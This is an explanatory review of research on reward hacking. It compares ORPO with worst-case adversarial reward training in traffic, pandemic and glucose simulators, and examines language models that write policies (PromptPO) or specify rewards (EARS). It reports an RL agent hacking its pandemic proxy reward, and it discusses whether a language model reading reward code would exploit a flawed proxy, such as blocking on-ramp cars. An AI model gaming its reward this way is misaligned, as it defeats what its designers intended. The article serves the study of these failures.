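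Let P be the proxy, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Any true reward that fits the assumption, rescaled in the same way, is

R = rP + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with P. The opponent can choose only Z. It does most damage by making Z low in the situations that the new policy visits more often than the base policy does, after allowing for visits that the proxy itself explains. The lowest return then equals Liu and colleagues' bound on the gain in true reward, given earlier:

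r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

As before, g is the gain in proxy reward and χ² is the departure from the base policy. Liu and colleagues derive this result with Lagrange multipliers and use it as the training objective.

In the same units, Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, maximises g − √(1 − r²) · √χ². There are two differences:

- Dividing the new objective by r shows that its penalty has a coefficient of √(1 − r²)/r, while ORPO's is √(1 − r²). The two are similar for a good proxy (0.48 and 0.44 when r is 0.9) but not for a poor one (3.2 and 0.95 when r is 0.3).
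- The new penalty subtracts g² from χ², so the agent pays nothing for the part of its departure that directly earns proxy reward.

These differences can change which policy wins. Here are two invented policies, with r = 0.8:

| | g | χ² | ORPO's objective | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | **0.80** |
| Policy B | 2 | 6 | **0.53** | 0.75 |

Policy B earns twice as much extra proxy reward, but much of its difference from the base policy is unrelated to the proxy, which gives the opponent more to exploit.

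If the agent reaches a state that the base policy never reaches, the opponent can make the reward there arbitrarily bad. The method therefore depends on a good discriminator. Liu and colleagues also run ORPO with their own, longer discriminator training, so that they can separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the objective.

### An opponent that can change only the weights

The worst reward in such a large set may be absurd, so a second version of the method only lets the opponent reweight a known list of features, such as speed, acceleration and headway in traffic. The weights cannot be negative, and the resulting reward must still satisfy the correlation constraint. The researchers first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes the opponent's best choice easy to compute.

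Designers can also use the weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. In traffic, the opponent usually put most weight on headway, which suggests the agents had neglected their distance from the car in front. Liu and colleagues did not use this version for glucose, where both rewards have only one term.

### Similar true rewards, very different worst cases

Liu and colleagues trained five agents per method. In the table, "true" is the unscaled true reward and "worst" is the return under the opponent's reward. The base policy's worst-case return is 0 by definition.

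| Method | Traffic, true | Traffic, worst | Pandemic, true | Pandemic, worst | Glucose, true | Glucose, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 | −79,700 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −49,700 | −27.5 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −48,300 | −8.8 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48,200 | −1.7 |
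| Worst-case training, weights only | −675 | −11,900 | −9.90 | −682,000 | – | – |

Of the trained agents, those from worst-case training have by far the best worst-case returns. Their true rewards are close to those of ORPO with the longer discriminator training, and nearly equal in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The original ORPO has the highest true reward in traffic. It also does best in the tomato grid (9.10, against 8.24 for worst-case training) and the chatbot task (16.51 against 16.32).

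In the pandemic task, the original ORPO agent hacked its reward. Its proxy reward rose from −12.01 to −10.61, while its true reward fell below the base policy's. The two rewards differ only in political cost, so the agent lost 1.4 less on health and restrictions but incurred 2.2 in political cost. The weights-only agent incurred more political cost, about 4.0, but lost 6.1 less elsewhere, so it had the higher true reward. The comparison may understate ORPO's performance, however. When Liu and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths in a separate experiment, ORPO's true reward ranged from −12.49 to −11.45, always above the −12.84 in the main results.

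### Whether the worst case is a fair yardstick

It makes sense to judge ORPO by its worst case, because Laidlaw and colleagues derived the method from a guaranteed minimum gain under the same assumption about r, and the worst-case return is the tightest such guarantee. A designer who cannot observe the true reward may reasonably prefer the agent with the better guarantee.

But none of the agents in the table is guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy it started from, because all their worst-case returns are negative. This holds even for a return of −268, which is much better than −19,600. The untrained base policy has a better worst-case return than every agent. Training could have copied that policy, so worst-case training also failed to maximise its own objective.

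The size of the numbers is another reason for caution. ORPO's pandemic figure of −5.3 million, even if it is a total over all 192 days, implies that the agent visits some situation over a billion times as often as the base policy does. Training batches of 3,860 simulated days are too small to confirm such a ratio, so the worst-case return depends heavily on the discriminator's output for very rare situations.

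ORPO was also tuned for true reward, while the new method was tuned for worst-case return. Liu and colleagues followed their rule for choosing r in the three practical simulators. In the tomato grid, the rule would have selected 0.2, but they used 0.4, which had the highest true reward and the least time in situations new to the base policy.

In a fairer test in the same paper, Liu and colleagues evaluated every agent on many possible rewards. For each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights that fit the assumption and averaged each agent's return. Worst-case training had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both the traffic and pandemic simulators. This result does not depend on a single extreme reward, although all the rewards still come from the set assumed in training.

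The weights-only version has the only positive worst-case returns, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, when its opponent is limited to the features in the proxy. Both fall below zero (−0.12 and −0.17) when the opponent can use the features of the true reward, such as political cost. The guarantee therefore fails if the designer has forgotten a feature, which was the original problem with the pandemic proxy.

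### Choosing the correlation

The method's results depend heavily on r, which users have to choose. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Only two produced an agent better than the base policy in traffic, and only three did in each of the other two simulators. ORPO beat the base policy at seven of its nine penalty settings in traffic, two in the pandemic simulator and six in glucose, although those settings were much closer together than the values of r.

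A strong penalty should at worst leave the agent with the base policy, so the poor results at low r probably come from errors in the estimated penalty, as with ORPO's strongest setting in glucose.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r, since 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in traffic and the tomato grid. But at those values, agents in the other two simulators did worse than the base policy, scoring about −19 compared with −12 in the pandemic simulator and about −116,000 compared with −79,700 in the glucose simulator.

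Their other suggestion is to measure the true reward in a sample of situations from the base policy, calculate a confidence interval for r, and train with the lower end of that interval. This is more principled, but if the interval is wide, its lower end could be one of the low values that worked badly.

### A language model as the policy optimiser

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill ask when a language model can replace a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their method, Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO), gives Gemini 3 Pro the Python code for the reward function and descriptions of the observations and actions. It does not explain how the simulated world responds to actions. The method works as follows:

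1. The model writes a program that summarises a run, for example by listing the highest and lowest values of quantities in the reward.
2. It writes ten candidate policies, each a short program that takes an observation and returns an action.
3. The researchers run each candidate in the simulator and calculate its total reward.
4. The model receives the results of the best candidate and writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier attempts.
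5. It writes ten new candidates, with the best earlier policies and its comments in view.

If a program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.

The comparison of PromptPO with PPO covered the three practical simulators and used three random seeds. In the pandemic task, PromptPO needed less than a sixtieth as many simulated steps as PPO. In traffic and glucose, its final policies earned more reward than PPO's within the training budget. PromptPO's policies in these simulators were all sets of human-readable rules, which the language model adjusted from round to round.

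Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill made the comparison uneven on purpose to learn how far a language model's prior knowledge can replace trial and error. Some of that knowledge may be too specific. In a maze task outside the suite, the model reproduced the standard maze from public documentation, so the researchers drew a new one. They did not similarly change the three practical simulators.

PromptPO also did well outside these simulators, matching or beating the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. It did worst when controlling simulated robots through the torque at each joint. The researchers expect it to do poorly too if the reward is a neural network, which the model cannot read as a formula. That would include the repaired rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

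### Which reward the model was maximising

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill say they used "the environment parameters and reward function" from Pan and colleagues, who defined at least two rewards for each of these tasks. They do not say whether they used the true reward or a proxy. They describe the pandemic goal as balancing economic and health outcomes, which fits the proxy slightly better because it leaves out politics.

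The meaning of the results depends on which reward PromptPO maximised. A score above PPO's would mean better driving if PromptPO maximised the true reward, but could mean that it blocked the on-ramp more effectively if it maximised average velocity.

A PPO agent learns about the reward only from the numbers it receives, but a language model can read the formula. It might immediately exploit the fact that stopped ramp cars barely lower the average speed, or it might infer the designer's intent and let the cars merge. A researcher could easily test this with the suite by giving the model the proxy's code and scoring its policies on the true reward. A person could also check the resulting program for a rule that stops cars on the ramp, which is much easier than inspecting a neural network.

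### Writing a reward without running the simulator

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a language model to specify the reward. Their method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), asks for comparisons between imagined runs, which avoids the repeated training and sampling that reward repair needs.

In the first stage, two copies of Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator. They list aims that people might have, discard those they cannot measure from the simulator's observations, and write a Python feature function for each remaining aim. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over a run.

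In the second stage, the program draws random totals from these ranges. Each set of totals represents an imagined run, which may be physically impossible. The program picks the pair of runs whose ranking is most uncertain, gets a judgment of which is better, and updates the feature weights. The two runs differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare.

Suppose that the features are the share of people critically ill and the severity of restrictions, each added up over the days of a run:

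| Question | Run 1: illness, restrictions | Run 2: illness, restrictions | Run 2 is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 50 | 1, 100 | illness has over 50 times the weight |
| Second | 2, 50 | 1, 170 | illness has over 120 times the weight |

If the answers are "run 2" and then "run 1", illness should have between 50 and 120 times the weight of restrictions. Further questions narrow the range, and none of this requires simulating an epidemic.

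### Two target rewards for each task

To test EARS against known answers, the researchers took two target rewards for each simulator from Pan and colleagues. The second of each pair closely matches the proxy in other versions of the suite: average velocity, the cost of treatment, or a pandemic reward without political cost. It is a legitimate target here because the experiment tests whether EARS can reproduce whatever reward a stakeholder asks for.

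The paper prints the formulas, including one for political cost. The first pandemic reward for each day is

r₁ = −10C − 10·U·(1 − ρ/0.005)² − 0.1·(L/4)^1.5 − 0.02·|ΔL|

C is the share of people critically ill, L is the restriction level and ρ is the share who were infected, critically ill or dead on the previous day. U is 1 if the government raises the level while ρ is below 0.005, and 0 otherwise. The second reward leaves out the term with U.

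In a town of 1,000, raising the level by one step when nobody is ill subtracts 10 points, as many as 100 days at the strictest level. With three people ill it subtracts 1.6, and with five or more it subtracts nothing. Keeping strict restrictions in place never incurs a political penalty. This penalty is narrower than Pan and colleagues' description suggests, and a government could avoid it by waiting until five people are ill.

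The formula may also explain the political costs in Liu and colleagues' results. The base policy imitates strategies such as tightening at ten infections, so its political cost would be zero. The ORPO agent's political cost of 2.2 points could come from a single step taken when two or three people were ill.

For glucose, the first reward penalises the Magni risk and, more lightly, insulin use. The second charges $0.32 per unit of insulin and about $0.13 for each reading below 70 mg/dL, so a patient who stayed below 70 all year would be charged the equivalent of ten emergency visits. Both rewards subtract 10 trillion if the patient dies. This penalty stops an agent from saving money by letting the patient die, but not from leaving glucose dangerously high.

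The first traffic reward combines speed, headway and acceleration, and the second is average velocity. Neither includes commute time. The speed term in the first is

1 − (root-mean-square gap between each car's speed and the target) / target

In the earlier invented merge, with a target of 30 m/s, this term is 0.80 if all 20 cars drive at 24 m/s and 0.68 if two cars stop on the ramp and the rest drive at 30 m/s. The term squares the gap between each car's speed and the target, so two stopped cars lower it more than 20 slightly slow ones. It is therefore higher when the ramp cars can merge, whereas average velocity is higher when they are blocked.

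### Descriptions for the language model

The researchers tested EARS with two kinds of instructions, both written by a language model that had information about the target reward. The "privileged" description comes from the reward's code and gives the trade-offs between its terms, such as equating an extra 1% of people in critical condition with the strictest restrictions. The "realistic" description lists goals, outcomes to avoid and rough priorities, as a careful official or doctor might.

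Despite their name, the privileged descriptions leave out some details of the rewards. The description of the first pandemic reward includes the political penalty that applies when infections are very low, but not the 0.5% threshold. The traffic description omits the target speed, and the glucose description mentions a non-linear risk formula without giving it.

Some realistic descriptions make a flawed proxy sound reasonable. The description for average velocity allows an automated car to wait briefly on the ramp to prevent a jam on the highway. Under the description for treatment cost, the agent should spend as little as possible while keeping the patient alive, and may allow higher blood sugar if treating it would cost more than it saves. A method that follows this second description faithfully will produce a reward that most patients would reject.

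### How close the written rewards came

The baseline, direct prompting, asks the language model to write the reward from the same description in one go. In EARS, a language model with the description answers the comparisons, by majority vote over three attempts. The researchers scored each reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, on which 1 is complete agreement with the target's ranking of the 500 runs. These are the averages over three repetitions with the privileged description:

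| Target reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health risk and insulin | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed, headway and acceleration | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average velocity | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did better than direct prompting in five of the six cases, most clearly for the health-based glucose reward. If there are no ties, a score of 0.84 means about 92% of pairs are in the right order, compared with about 60% for a score of 0.21. EARS was also much better with the realistic description of that reward (0.85 against 0.27). The one case where it did worse was the realistic description of the first traffic reward (−0.03 against 0.27).

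In every task, both methods reproduced the second reward more closely than the first. The second rewards are simpler, and average velocity needs only one line of code. A stakeholder who wanted the fuller objective, with political cost or safe headways, would have received a much less faithful reward than one who asked for the proxy. This is a reason to doubt that a language model will prevent misspecified rewards.

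Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the language model's answers with answers calculated from the target reward. With 2,000 calculated answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards, and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two glucose rewards. Using the simulator's raw observations instead of the features from the first stage lowered the glucose scores to 0.44 and 0.07.

These scores are probably too high. The target reward applies to real simulator steps, so it cannot be applied directly to an imagined run. The researchers fitted a translation between the two using the same 500 runs on which they later scored EARS, so the answers contained information about the test. The results with a language model answering do not have this problem, so they are better evidence for the method.

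All the scores are for rankings of runs that came from agents trained on the target reward. An agent trained on the written reward could find situations that none of those runs contain, but the researchers did not train one because of the computing required. They also leave open whether people could give sensible answers about imagined runs that could never happen.
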